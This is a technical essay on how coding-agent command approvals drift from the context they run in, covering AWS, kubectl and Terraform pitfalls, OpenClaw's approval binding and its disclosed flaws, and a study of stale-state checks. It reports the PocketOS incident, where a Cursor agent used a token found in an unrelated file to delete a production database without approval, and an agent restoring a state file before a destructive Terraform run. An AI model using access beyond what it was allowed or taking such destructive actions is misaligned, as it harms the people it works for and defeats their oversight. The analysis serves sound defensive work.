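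Even a strict sudo rule differs from an approval prompt, because an administrator writes the rule in advance and sudo applies it when the command runs. The rule can't go stale while a prompt waits for an answer, but the administrator has to know the command beforehand. That works for a routine task such as restarting a web server every week. A coding agent, however, may write hundreds of new commands in a day, and a rule broad enough to cover them all would exclude very little. A harness could instead record the context when a person approves a command, as OpenClaw does with the program's location.

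sudo also depends on a boundary that many agents lack. Dana can't edit the `sudoers` file without root's permission. If a harness keeps its rules in Dana's home folder and runs commands under Dana's account, an agent may be able to change the rules unless something else protects them.

The strict rule guards against four of the six changes that redirected Dana's deletion in the first section. It fixes the folder, the PATH and the arguments, and removes KUBECONFIG, so `kubectl` reads the settings in `deploy`'s home folder. But those settings still name a current cluster and account, and if someone switches them to production, sudo runs the same permitted command there. The rule also doesn't control the git branch. After `git checkout cleanup`, the `web` folder contains the version of `app.yaml` that lists the whole namespace, and sudo starts `kubectl` without reading that file.

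## Cloud profiles, cluster contexts and a Terraform destroy

Companies that use cloud servers and databases often keep test systems in one account and live systems in another. The two accounts tend to contain resources with the same names because the same scripts created them. A command to delete the table `carts` is therefore valid in either account, and a setting outside the command usually determines which table is deleted.

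### How the AWS command line picks an account

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, gives each account a 12-digit number. Its command-line tool, `aws`, sends login details called access keys instead of that number, and each pair of keys belongs to one account. Most users save their keys in a file, in named sets called credential profiles.

AWS documents many places where the tool looks for login details. The most common ones, in order of priority, are:

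1. the profile named with `--profile` in the command
2. the environment variables AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID and AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY
3. the profile named in the variable AWS_PROFILE, or the default profile if nobody has set it
4. on a server rented from AWS, the role that the owner attached to that server

Suppose Dana fixes a problem in production one morning and exports production's two access-key variables in a terminal. After lunch, Dana sets AWS_PROFILE to `staging` in the same terminal and starts an agent there. The agent proposes this command:

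```
aws dynamodb delete-table --table-name carts
```

DynamoDB is an AWS database service. Its table names have to be unique only within one account and one region (the geographic area where AWS keeps the data), so staging and production can both have a `carts` table. The tool puts the request together from three settings:

| Setting | Source | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | AWS_PROFILE | `staging` |
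| Region | The `staging` profile | `eu-west-1` |
| Access keys | The variables left over from the morning | Production's keys |

The command deletes the production table. The leftover keys replace only the login details in the profile, so the region still comes from `staging`. If production were in another region, the command would probably fail because it couldn't find the table, so the mistake is most dangerous when the two environments are most alike.

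An agent that tries to be careful can make this worse by writing `AWS_PROFILE=staging` in front of the command. That looks explicit, so a reader would reasonably approve it, but the leftover keys take priority and the command still deletes the production table. Only `--profile staging` overrides the keys. Removing every setting isn't always safe either, because on a rented server `aws` then falls back to the server's own role, which may belong to production.

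The command `aws sts get-caller-identity` checks with AWS which account the current keys belong to, whereas Cursor's footer just repeats a setting.

### A current cluster that terminals share

In the AWS example, the leftover variables affected only one terminal and the programs started from it. With `kubectl`, a person can redirect an agent's command from a different window. Running `kubectl config use-context` changes the current cluster in the user's default settings file, which switches every terminal that uses that file.

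```
Window 1 (agent)                        Window 2 (Dana)

current context is staging
prompt: kubectl delete -f app.yaml

kubectl config use-context prod

kubectl get pods
Dana approves the prompt
kubectl reads the file and finds prod
```

Dana switched clusters only to run `kubectl get pods`, which lists running programs and changes nothing, so the switch wouldn't feel risky. The prompt in the first window still shows the same text, and even if it had included `staging` when it opened, that would now be out of date.

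Adding `--context staging` to the command prevents this, because that option overrides the stored context. Dana could also use KUBECONFIG to give the agent its own settings file, so that switching contexts in another window would not affect it. However, KUBECONFIG can list several files, and `kubectl` takes the current context from the first file that sets one, so an install script that puts another file at the front of the list can change the cluster without anyone running `use-context`.

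Google Cloud's tool, `gcloud`, has a similar design. It groups settings such as the project and account into named configurations, which it keeps in a folder belonging to the user, according to Google Cloud's *Managing gcloud CLI configurations*. Activating a configuration in one terminal therefore normally affects other terminals. The `--configuration` option or the variable `CLOUDSDK_ACTIVE_CONFIG_NAME` can select one for a single command, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud topic configurations*.

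### The wrong cluster, before coding agents

People made this mistake well before coding agents existed. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2020-09-21* (2020) describes a script that was supposed to delete a test cluster. The `kubectl` context pointed to `live-1`, the production cluster, so the script deleted several of that cluster's components, including the ingress controller. The ingress controller passes outside traffic to the cluster's services, so some users could no longer reach them.

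The team made the main repairs within 38 minutes of noticing the problem, but needed 3 hours and 14 minutes to resolve it fully. One group of services stayed offline after the ingress controller was back because its address records still pointed to the old load balancer, which spreads traffic over several servers.

Less than eight months later, the same team had a similar accident. In the Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2021-05-10* (2021), a team member ran `terraform destroy` on components of what they thought was a test cluster, but it was the Manager cluster, which ran the team's deployment system. They noticed immediately, but the repair took more than four and a half hours. Afterwards, the team planned to look into ways to avoid applying changes to the wrong cluster.

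The person who typed that command knew the systems well, so familiarity with the context is weak protection. An agent can also change the context, and using one puts the approver further from the terminal where the change happens.

### What `terraform destroy` deletes

HashiCorp's Terraform creates cloud resources from text files called the configuration. The configuration might specify one network and one database, but it doesn't record which real network and database Terraform created. Terraform keeps that information in a state file. By default, this file is named `terraform.tfstate` and stored in Terraform's working directory, according to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*.

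`terraform destroy` deletes every object that Terraform manages in that setup. The command doesn't name any of them. Terraform gets their identities from the state file, so two state files can give the same command different targets. Here is a simplified example with invented names:

```
                       State file A          State file B
network                net-duplicate         net-live
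database               db-duplicate          db-live

terraform destroy      deletes duplicates    deletes production
```

If the state file is missing, Terraform has no record of existing resources and plans to create everything again. This is inconvenient, but `terraform destroy` can't delete the live database when the state is empty.

### The loss of a course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and related subjects. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code ran a Terraform command that deleted the production systems behind the DataTalks.Club course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

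Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* that the evening began with a plan to move an unrelated website to AWS and add it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. Claude Code advised keeping the two separate. Grigorev shared the setup anyway, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had recently moved to a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform planned to build the whole platform again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalled that the plan had about a hundred new resources, when five or six would have been normal. Claude Code was already applying the plan because Grigorev had started the agent in a mode that skips approval prompts. Terraform had created some duplicate resources by the time Grigorev stopped the run.

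The rest happened in this order:

1. Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with the `aws` tool and delete only those.
2. During the cleanup, Grigorev packed the Terraform folder on the old computer into an archive, with the production state file in it, and copied it to the new laptop.
3. Grigorev pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the duplicates with the real resources.
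4. The agent unpacked the archive into the working Terraform folder. The production state file replaced the one that listed the duplicates, and Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent had trouble deleting some of the duplicates one by one and suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way.
6. Grigorev agreed, and Terraform deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the machines that ran the platform.

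Fortune (2026) gave the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That explains the duplicates but not the deletion. With the new laptop's own state file in place, `terraform destroy` would have removed the duplicates, as Grigorev expected. The command became dangerous only after the agent restored the missing state file, which would normally be the right way to repair the setup. The restored file was older than the duplicates and couldn't have listed them, so the command probably left behind any that the agent hadn't already deleted.

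### Did Grigorev consent to the command?

Grigorev consented to the command as written. According to the post, Grigorev didn't stop the agent because the suggestion was logical. In the interview, Grigorev remembers thinking "Let's nuke it" and accepts responsibility for the loss. But Grigorev may never have formally approved the command, since Claude Code was skipping its approval prompts.

Terraform's own confirmation was skipped too. `terraform destroy` normally lists what it will delete and waits for someone to type `yes`, but Grigorev's timeline includes an auto-approve command, which bypasses that prompt. The list was the only place where the live database would have appeared by name before the deletion. Even with the prompt left on, the list would have gone to the agent as command output, so it would have protected a person only if the harness showed it to them before anyone answered.

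This is a clear case of execution-context drift. Grigorev expected the command to use a state file that listed duplicate resources, but it ran with one that listed production. The same command would have been harmless with the state file Grigorev expected.

It was the hidden kind of drift because, in Grigorev's account, the agent had replaced the state file before it suggested the command. Nothing relevant changed between his approval and the deletion, so a harness that compared the file's contents at approval with those just before execution would have found no difference and let the command run. Grigorev needed to see what the state file contained before approving the command.

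An approval prompt for every command might have helped one step earlier, when the agent unpacked the archive. But Grigorev would have had to notice the destination folder and realize it already contained a state file, which is a lot to expect of someone in the middle of a cleanup close to midnight.

### What came back

Grigorev expected to restore the database from that day's 2 a.m. backup, but AWS had deleted the automated backups along with the database. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10 percent to the monthly bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that customers couldn't see. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, by which time Grigorev had rebuilt the network and other parts with Terraform. One restored table had 1,943,200 rows.

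Several of Grigorev's later changes would have interrupted this chain of events. The state file is now in S3, AWS's file storage, so a new laptop gets the right one automatically. Grigorev has turned on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS. It works whichever state file a command uses, although an agent with enough permissions could turn it off. A nightly job copies the data to storage that Terraform doesn't manage. According to the post, agents no longer run Terraform commands. They can draw up a plan, but Grigorev reads it and runs the commands.

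### PocketOS and a token from another file

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The database was hosted at Railway, the hosting company whose users lost data through Prisma. The result was similar to Grigorev's, but the cause was different.

Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in the staging environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, looked for a way to do so, and found a Railway token (a long code that works as a login) in an unrelated file. The company had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent the deletion request directly to Railway,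 which carried it out at once.

No active profile had drifted here. The request contained both the token and the volume's ID, so it would have deleted the same volume from any terminal, regardless of the folder, variables or current project. Crane also doesn't mention a prompt or any consent to the deletion. If nobody approved it, there was no approver whose assumed context could differ from the actual one.

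The agent may well have been wrong about the target. When Crane asked it to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the task it was doing. A person who saw the request in a prompt would have had a chance to stop it because it was plainly a deletion, though they couldn't have told from the volume's ID which environment the volume belonged to.

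Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it did offer narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single environment, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway then recovered the deleted data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway also changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did on its website. That delay helps in every case in this section because it works regardless of why somebody sent the wrong request.

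### Four remedies applied to four cases

The table compares four ways to prevent these accidents. Two of its columns cover Dana's examples of drift in the account or cluster, and the other two cover Grigorev's state file and the PocketOS token.

| Remedy | Leftover AWS keys | Cluster switched during a prompt | Replaced state file | Token from another file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the profile or context in the command | Works with `--profile` | Works | No effect | No effect |
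| Print the resolved account in the prompt | Warns Dana | Prints the old cluster | Prints the expected account | Prints an account that the request doesn't use |
| Refuse unexpected account numbers | Works for Terraform, not for `aws` | No effect | No effect, since the account is right | No effect |
| Give the agent separate credentials | Works if the agent doesn't inherit the old keys | Works if they can't reach production | Works only if they can't delete the database | Works only if the agent can't read other tokens |

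### Naming the profile or context

Writing `--profile`, `--context` or `--configuration` in every command takes almost no effort, and it makes the target part of what the person approves. It also makes standing approvals safer, because a rule that allows exactly `kubectl --context staging delete -f app.yaml` won't cover the same deletion with `--context prod`.

But these names are only labels in a file on Dana's machine. If someone pasted production keys into the `staging` profile, a command run with `--profile staging` acts on production. Similarly, when two settings files define a `kubectl` context called `staging`, `kubectl` uses the definition in the file that comes first.

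The `--profile` option also affects only the program that receives it. If Dana approves `make deploy` and the Makefile calls `aws` without a profile, each call uses the environment variables. Terraform has no `--profile` option for AWS, so it takes the profile from its configuration or the environment.

### Printing the resolved account

A harness could look up the account before it shows a prompt, for example with `aws sts get-caller-identity`. This would catch the leftover keys if the lookup used the same variables and options as the command. Many people wouldn't recognize a 12-digit account number, so the prompt would also need to show a name, such as "production", from a list that somebody maintains.

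CodegeassBala asked for a similar check in the HashiCorp forum thread *How can I verify which AWS account CDKTF/Terraform is targeting during plan?* CDKTF lets developers write Terraform configurations in ordinary programming languages. If a developer forgot to specify the AWS settings for one part of a project, Terraform used whichever account the developer was logged in to. A reply gave a few lines of configuration that print the account number in Terraform's plan.

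For Terraform, the plan is the better place to look because it also lists the resources. According to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*, `terraform plan -destroy` shows what a destroy would delete without deleting it. In Grigorev's case, the account number would have looked normal, but the list would have included the live database.

Xia (2019), in *How Spotify Accidentally Deleted All Its Kube Clusters with No User Impact*, describes deleting a 50-node production cluster by mistake. Spotify's team began managing its clusters with Terraform to prevent a repeat. A month later, review builds changed shared state without anyone realizing, two changes went in out of order, and the team lost more clusters. It eventually attached the dry-run output to each proposed change for reviewers to read, and made the review fail if the output contained words such as "destroy". That check would have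 stopped Grigorev's command too. It also stops every deletion a team wants, so someone has to be able to override it, and they may get used to doing so.

### Refusing unexpected accounts

Terraform can check the account number itself:

```
provider "aws" {
  region              = "eu-west-1"
  allowed_account_ids = ["111111111111"]
}
```

If the login details belong to any other account, Terraform stops with an error. The check happens when the command runs, so it works however long the prompt was open, and nobody has to recognize a number. For the `aws` tool, an agent can write a similar test into the command:

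```
test "$(aws sts get-caller-identity --query Account --output text)" = 111111111111 &&
aws dynamodb delete-table --table-name carts
```

With production's leftover keys, the first line gets a different number and the deletion never starts.

Terraform's account check is easy to put in the wrong place because the settings for storing state in S3 also have an `allowed_account_ids` option. HashiCorp describes this option as a way "to prevent potential destruction of a live environment", but also suggests keeping all state files in a separate administrative account and switching to a staging or production role to change resources. With that setup, the check on the state storage always runs against the administrative account and passes, so the `provider` block, which controls the resources, needs its own check.

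In the same arrangement, the role depends on the selected Terraform workspace, a named copy of the state. This usefully keeps the state and the account consistent, but one stored selection now switches both. If Dana expects `staging` but somebody has selected `production`, the command will use the production account, which matches the selected workspace. A list that allows both accounts won't stop it.

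The check is also part of the project's files, so another git branch may not have it. An agent with permission to edit the project can also change the number, perhaps while trying to fix the error the check produced.

### Separate credentials for the agent

If the agent's credentials work only in staging, most of these mistakes end in an error message. AWS's *Security best practices* recommends roles with temporary credentials and only the permissions the work requires. Temporary credentials would also have helped in Dana's first example if they had expired over lunch.

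This works only if the agent can't find other credentials. PocketOS stored a powerful token in a file that its agent could read. An ordinary laptop has the same weakness, because `aws` keeps all of a user's saved profiles in one folder. An agent running under Dana's account can normally read that folder, or add `--profile prod` to a command. A sandbox without the host's credentials would prevent this.

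Separate credentials also need separate environments. Grigorev wanted the new website to share a network with the live platform, so an agent limited to a test account couldn't have done the job. In the interview, Grigorev argued that an agent shouldn't be able to reach production at all, but kept everything in one AWS account because a second seemed like too much work for one person. The new website did get its own Terraform project and state file, so a `terraform destroy` meant for the website should no longer affect the course platform, as long as the agent runs the command in the right folder.

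## How OpenClaw ties an approval to its execution context

The harness records parts of the execution context along with the approval, and blocks the command if they no longer match. This binding is meant to stop a command whose context has drifted before it runs, while separate credentials limit the damage it can do if it does run.

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people can message through chat apps such as Slack and Telegram, and it can run shell commands on its owner's machines. Its main process, the gateway, runs the agent. The owner can pair other machines, called nodes, with the gateway.

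Suppose Dana runs the gateway on a laptop and has paired a build server with it as a node. The agent proposes a command for the server, and Dana reads the prompt on a phone, with no way to look at the server's folders or settings from there. According to the advanced page of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the request stays open for 30 minutes by default, so a lot can change on the server before Dana answers.

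### Four steps between proposal and run

The main page of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes how an approved command reaches a node. The code for version 2026.3.1, in OpenClaw's *refactor!: remove versioned system-run approval contract*, fills in the details:

1. The gateway sends the proposed command to the node, which prepares a plan. The plan contains the exact arguments, the real path of the working directory, the command's text, and the agent and session that made the request.
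2. The gateway stores the plan with the approval request. It also stores a record for later comparison, which includes a hash (a short code computed from data) of any environment variables sent with the command.
3. After Dana approves, the gateway takes the command and directory from the stored plan and sends them to the node.
4. If the program that made the request has since changed the command, directory, agent or session, the gateway rejects the run as an approval mismatch.

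The node prepares the plan because it can look up its own folders and programs. This is better than Cursor's footer, which only repeated the directory the agent had asked for. Since version 2026.3.1, the gateway has refused any node approval request that lacks a plan.

The plan stores the arguments as a list because the displayed text doesn't reliably identify a command. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes an earlier fault in which OpenClaw identified an approval by a slightly tidied copy of the command, so the program that ran could differ from the one in the prompt.

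The execution context also includes the machine. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), approvals once didn't specify a node, so an approval for one machine could be used on another. Dana could approve a command for a build server and have it run on a live one.

### What OpenClaw added in early 2026

OpenClaw added most of these checks within a few weeks, as people reported gaps in the earlier ones.

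| Version | What OpenClaw began to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.25 | Whether the working directory is a symbolic link; if so, it refuses | The link could lead to another folder by the time the command ran |
| 2026.2.26 | Exact arguments, directory, agent, session and a hash of the requested variables | An approval could cover a run with different variables |
| 2026.2.26 | Changeable links higher up in the directory's path; if it finds one, it refuses | The same path could lead to another folder |
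| 2026.3.1 | The program's real location | A bare name could lead to another program after approval |
| 2026.4.2 | Variable names, by the same rules at approval and execution | Some variables could reach the command without being in the hash |

A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. Many websites have a link called `current` that points to the newest release. Suppose Dana approves a command to run in `/srv/shop/current` while the link points to `releases/41`, and a routine deployment then switches the link to `releases/42`. The command would run in a different folder even though the approved path hadn't changed. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's system.run approval TOCTOU via mutable symlink cwd target on node host* (2026) classifies the original weakness as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

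The first fix refused such a link as the working directory but still allowed links higher up in the path. In `/srv/shop/current/web`, for example, `web` is a real folder but `current` is a link. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes the second fix, which rejects these links if they can change. Dana can avoid both refusals by giving the real path, `/srv/shop/releases/41/web`, which also makes the prompt clearer.

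OpenClaw added the variable hash in a fix described in another notice, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* (2026). Before that fix, it could accept an old approval that had no such hash. It now refuses approvals without one.

Program locations were harder to get right. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) explains why version 2026.3.1 replaced bare names such as `tr` with full paths such as `/usr/bin/tr`. This resembles a `sudo` rule with an absolute path, except that OpenClaw finds the path when it prepares the plan. But the change altered the meaning of some commands, and the project corrected it in version 2026.3.2, according to NixOS.

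Replacing a program's path can change how the program runs. For example, the `python` in a virtual environment is often a symbolic link to the system's Python. If a harness followed the link and ran `/usr/bin/python3` directly, Python would no longer find the project's packages. According to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, the gateway now avoids this problem for some approved commands by starting the program through its original path while still checking where the link leads.

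The last fix in the table, from GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), concerns two parts of OpenClaw that had different rules for which variable names were valid. One part computed the hash and the other started the command. A binding is reliable only if both parts follow the same rules, and each new field adds another place where their rules could differ.

### A changed language setting

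Here is a harmless case in which the binding denies a run. Dana's agent wants to sort a list of names on the build server:

```
sort names.txt
```

The calling program sends the variable `LC_ALL=C` with the command. `LC_ALL` sets language conventions, including sort order, and the value `C` puts all capital letters before all lowercase ones. While Dana is reading the prompt, the program restarts under the laptop's normal language settings and rebuilds the request with `LC_ALL=en_US.UTF-8`, which normally sorts `anna` before `Bob`.

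The values below follow the format in OpenClaw's code, but the hashes are invented. The node runs the command through a shell, so the shell is the first argument.

```
             Stored with the approval         Sent for the run
arguments    /bin/sh  -lc  "sort names.txt"   the same
directory    /home/dana/shop/web              the same
agent        main                             the same
session      agent:main:main                  the same
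variables    LC_ALL=C                         LC_ALL=en_US.UTF-8
hash         91c4...                          e07b...
```

The gateway compares the fields and allows the run only if all of them match:

allowed = (same arguments) and (same directory) and (same agent) and (same session) and (same hash)

The first four conditions are true and the last is false, so the gateway denies the run with the code `APPROVAL_ENV_MISMATCH`, and the agent has to request approval again. If the program had sent the same variables in a different order, the run would have gone ahead, because OpenClaw sorts them by name before computing the hash.

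If the directory had changed instead, the result might depend on the version. A copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* shipped with version 2026.6.9 describes the command being rejected, but a project test for 2026.3.1 checks that the gateway ignores the changed values and runs the stored plan. Either way, the command doesn't run in a directory that Dana never approved. Rejection is still better, because an agent that doesn't know the gateway used the stored plan may think the output came from the new directory, the same kind of confusion that Cursor's footer caused.

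### What Dana can see before approving

Binding compares the context at approval with the context at execution. It can't check whether Dana understood the context when approving the command. If Dana thinks `/home/dana/shop/web` on the server is a test copy and it is the live site, OpenClaw will bind the approval to the wrong target. For the same reason, binding wouldn't have saved Grigorev's database.

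The approval request sent to Dana's phone or chat app includes the directory's real path, though Dana sees it only if the app displays it. OpenClaw also includes the names of the variables sent with a command. In March 2026, OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): surface env override keys in exec approvals* added these names to requests for commands that run on the gateway itself.

That change covers names but not values. Leaving out values makes sense for passwords, since prompts may appear in a group chat. But for a variable like KUBECONFIG, the name alone doesn't show whether the command will act on staging or production. A harness could show the values of variables that contain only a file path and hide the rest.

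### What the binding leaves out

According to its documentation, OpenClaw ties the approval of a command on a node to the real directory, the exact arguments, any requested environment variables and, where possible, the program's location. In some cases, it also ties the approval to one script file. Neither the documented list nor the record in the March code includes inherited environment variables, credential files, the active cluster or the git branch.

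The table returns to Dana's `kubectl delete -f app.yaml`, now on a node. In each row, one thing changes while the prompt is open.

| What changes | What happens after Dana approves |
|---|---|
| The directory in the request | The command runs in the approved directory or not at all |
| The program that PATH leads to | The node may miss the change, because `kubectl` runs inside a shell |
| KUBECONFIG, through a startup file on the node | The command uses the new value |
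| An alias | Usually nothing, because OpenClaw restores saved aliases only on the gateway |
| The current cluster or saved credentials | The command acts on the new cluster, or under the new account |
| The git branch | The command deletes whatever the new branch's `app.yaml` lists |

The program's location is a partial exception. OpenClaw can pin a program that it starts directly, but for commands inside a shell it doesn't keep every program's location while waiting for a person's answer. The node starts checking those programs only when the approved command arrives. OpenClaw acknowledges this limit. The gateway records the location of each program in an ordinary command before review and checks it again before launch. If an install script puts another `kubectl` earlier in PATH during the wait, the gateway denies the run.

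Inherited variables are a bigger gap. OpenClaw adds the requested variables to the environment the command inherits, but the hash covers only the requested ones. In the March code, the node also uses a login shell, which reads startup files such as `.profile`. Someone who adds `export KUBECONFIG=/home/dana/.kube/prod.yaml` to that file can redirect Dana's command without changing the hash. They could do this a week before the prompt, and Dana would see no sign of it.

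OpenClaw can also drop variables that an agent requests on purpose. For commands that run through a shell, it passes on only a few requested variables, mainly for language, colors and terminal type, and KUBECONFIG isn't among them. If that restriction also applies to the shell that the node adds, an agent can request the staging file, Dana can approve the request, and `kubectl` will still use the node's default settings. The hash would match because the request never changed. `sudo` has the same weakness when it drops a variable and runs the command anyway.

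OpenClaw handles GitHub logins more strictly when users have it manage one for commands on the gateway. It looks up the chosen login each time it starts such a command, and if that login isn't available, it blocks the command instead of falling back on another saved login. The same behavior would be useful for cloud accounts. But OpenClaw selects the login when the command starts, and its documentation doesn't mention storing the login with the approval.

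### Why files are difficult to bind

The active cluster, saved credentials and git branch come from files that a program reads after it starts. To bind them to an approval, OpenClaw would need to identify which files matter to each program. It tries to do this for scripts. If Dana approves `bash deploy.sh`, OpenClaw records the contents of `deploy.sh` and denies the run if the script changes before it starts.

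This catches a git checkout that brings in a different `deploy.sh`, but not one that leaves the script unchanged and alters a settings file the script reads. Hossen's figures suggest that the second case happens often. `kubectl` isn't a script interpreter, so nothing in OpenClaw's documentation suggests that OpenClaw would record `app.yaml`.

Recording every file is impractical, since even a small program may read hundreds. Hashing the whole project folder would cover the branch but not `.kube/config` in Dana's home folder, and it would cancel an approval whenever another agent saved a file in the project.

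It's more practical to name the missing context in the command, because OpenClaw already binds the approval to the command's exact arguments. If the agent proposes `kubectl --context staging delete -f app.yaml`, the cluster's label is one of those arguments. Similarly, the agent can include `--profile` in an AWS command or put a test of the current branch before a git command.

### Standing approvals have less context

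Dana can answer a prompt with `allow-always`, which adds an entry to that agent's list. The entry can match the program's path and, optionally, its arguments. The documented fields also include the original command and the time of the last match, but not a working directory, a session or a set of variables.

So an entry saved for `kubectl delete -f app.yaml` in `web` can match the same command in `billing`. OpenClaw would then run it without a prompt, and Dana would have no chance to notice that the folder had changed. This is odd, because OpenClaw handles the directory of a single approval so carefully. A standing approval lasts much longer, so its execution context has more time to drift.

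Adding the directory to each entry, as Codex apparently does for some session approvals, would fix Dana's case at the price of more prompts.

### Off by default

By default, OpenClaw runs commands freely on the gateway and on nodes, without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls this an intentional choice for a single trusted owner. Without a prompt there is no approval to bind, so the protections above apply only to people who have turned prompts on. To do that, they have to change the setting for commands and tighten the approval file on the machine that will run the commands. OpenClaw doesn't publish how many people do this.

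The project also describes approvals as a guard for the owner's intentions, and it recommends sandboxes or separate machines to keep hostile users apart. That limit matters on a shared server, but it matters less here because most of the accidents in this account involved only trusted parties. Dana, a second agent or a deployment script can change a folder at the wrong moment by accident.

OpenClaw treats anyone who can change the gateway's files as a trusted operator. As with other harnesses, that may include an agent running under the same account.

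### How serious were the flaws?

According to the GitHub Advisory Database, the notice about environment variables applied only to people who ran commands on nodes, had approvals turned on and relied on them as a check. An attacker also needed access to an existing approval's ID. Most single-user setups didn't work this way, so the notice describes the practical exposure as "typically lower".

That judgment covers one flaw, which the database rates as low, but it rates the flaw involving links higher up in the path as high. GitLab rates the program-location flaw 7.5 out of 10, while VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.1* (2026) rates it 4.4 on a newer version of the same scale.

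These scores estimate what someone could do by deliberately exploiting a flaw, not how often a folder or variable changes by accident while a command waits for approval. An owner who runs one agent on one laptop probably gets little from the binding, since there is no node and the owner usually answers the prompt quickly. An accidental change is much more likely with several agents and a server that other people deploy to.

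### Harmless changes that OpenClaw refuses

Strict matching also stops harmless commands, such as one where the only difference would have been the order of a list of names. A routine software update during the wait can have the same result, because on the gateway OpenClaw also hashes any program file that the user can write to.

When a command runs code through an interpreter such as Python or Node, OpenClaw must identify exactly one local file to record. If it can't, it refuses the command, even if Dana would approve it. This rule blocks package scripts, for example, which are the usual way to build or test a JavaScript project. GitHub Advisory Database (2026) dates the rule to version 2026.3.11, after OpenClaw had let some script runners through without recording their files.

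By refusing, OpenClaw avoids implying a check that it can't make. But coding agents often run package scripts. For these cases, OpenClaw's documentation suggests a sandbox, a separate machine, an explicit entry on the list of allowed programs, or running without approvals. The last two only require changing settings, which is less work than building a sandbox, so a busy developer will be tempted to choose them. The developer would then lose the directory and variable checks as well.

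A refusal after approval is less disruptive. Dana gets a second prompt and loses a minute or two, which is worthwhile for `kubectl delete` but not for `sort`. OpenClaw could save some of that time by showing what changed, as in "LC_ALL was `C` and is now `en_US.UTF-8`", with secret values hidden. Dana could then judge the difference without working out why the same command needs approval again.

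## Re-checking state before execution, and isolating the agent

OpenClaw refused Dana's `sort` command because a language setting had changed, even though the change could only have affected the order of a list. Ignoring such changes would avoid these refusals but also let some harmful commands through. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how often different checks make each of these mistakes.

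### A snapshot that changes before its promotion

ShiftGuard is a test system with sixteen operations that an agent might perform on shared infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job or granting someone a role. An agent reads the current state and proposes an operation, then something changes before the operation takes effect. Each harmful change has a harmless counterpart that leaves the operation valid.

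In one of these operations, the agent promotes a snapshot, a saved copy of some data, for others to use. The agent sees that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, that policy allows the promotion, and that the record is at version 17. ShiftGuard compares three checks. A global check blocks the promotion if anything in the system has changed, and a version check blocks it if this record is no longer at version 17. A fact check tests only whether the snapshot is still valid, intact, unpromoted and allowed.

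| Change before the promotion | Global check | Version check | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails; the record moves to version 18 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| An audit entry changes; the record moves to version 18 | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| Someone adds a monitoring note; the record stays at version 17 | Refuses | Allows | Allows |

Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. In simplified form, the version check and the fact check look like this:

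```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 'sales' AND version = 17;

UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 'sales' AND validation = 'PASSED' AND promoted = false
  AND policy = 'ALLOWED' AND integrity = 'OK';
```

The database tests the conditions and makes the change in a single statement, which closes the time-of-check to time-of-use gap for that record.

The researchers ran 3,520 scripted attempts per check on a real PostgreSQL database. They also tested a separate check, in which a program reads the record, decides, and then writes unconditionally. The percentages are shares of all attempts.

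| Check | Unsafe changes made | Valid operations blocked | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Version | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Fact | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The version check blocked 80 percent of the attempts with a harmless change, and the global check blocked all of them. The fact check couldn't have completed every attempt, because it should refuse after many of the harmful changes.

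The researchers also collected 3,456 proposals from three small language models and replayed each one under every check, so that variation in the models' answers couldn't affect the comparison. With no check, 39.3 percent of the proposals led to unsafe changes. The version check and the fact check both prevented all of these changes, but the version check also blocked a valid operation in 31.5 percent of cases, while the fact check blocked none.

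### Wrong version numbers and missing facts

In the replay, one variant of the version check used the number the model wrote in its proposal instead of the one the harness recorded, and it let unsafe changes through in 4.9 percent of cases. Suppose a model reads version 17 but writes 18. If validation then fails and the record moves to 18, the numbers match and the bad snapshot is released. Phi-4-mini, one of the three models, wrote a wrong number in 43.7 percent of its proposals. A harness should therefore look up the context itself, as OpenClaw's nodes do for the working directory, rather than rely on the agent to report it.

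The fact check has a different weakness because it depends on someone listing the right facts. When the researchers added five dangers that weren't on the list, such as an approval that expires before the agent uses it, the fact check missed all five. The version check caught the three that changed the record itself. The other two, a new reference to a file and an exhausted quota, were in different tables, so all three checks missed them.

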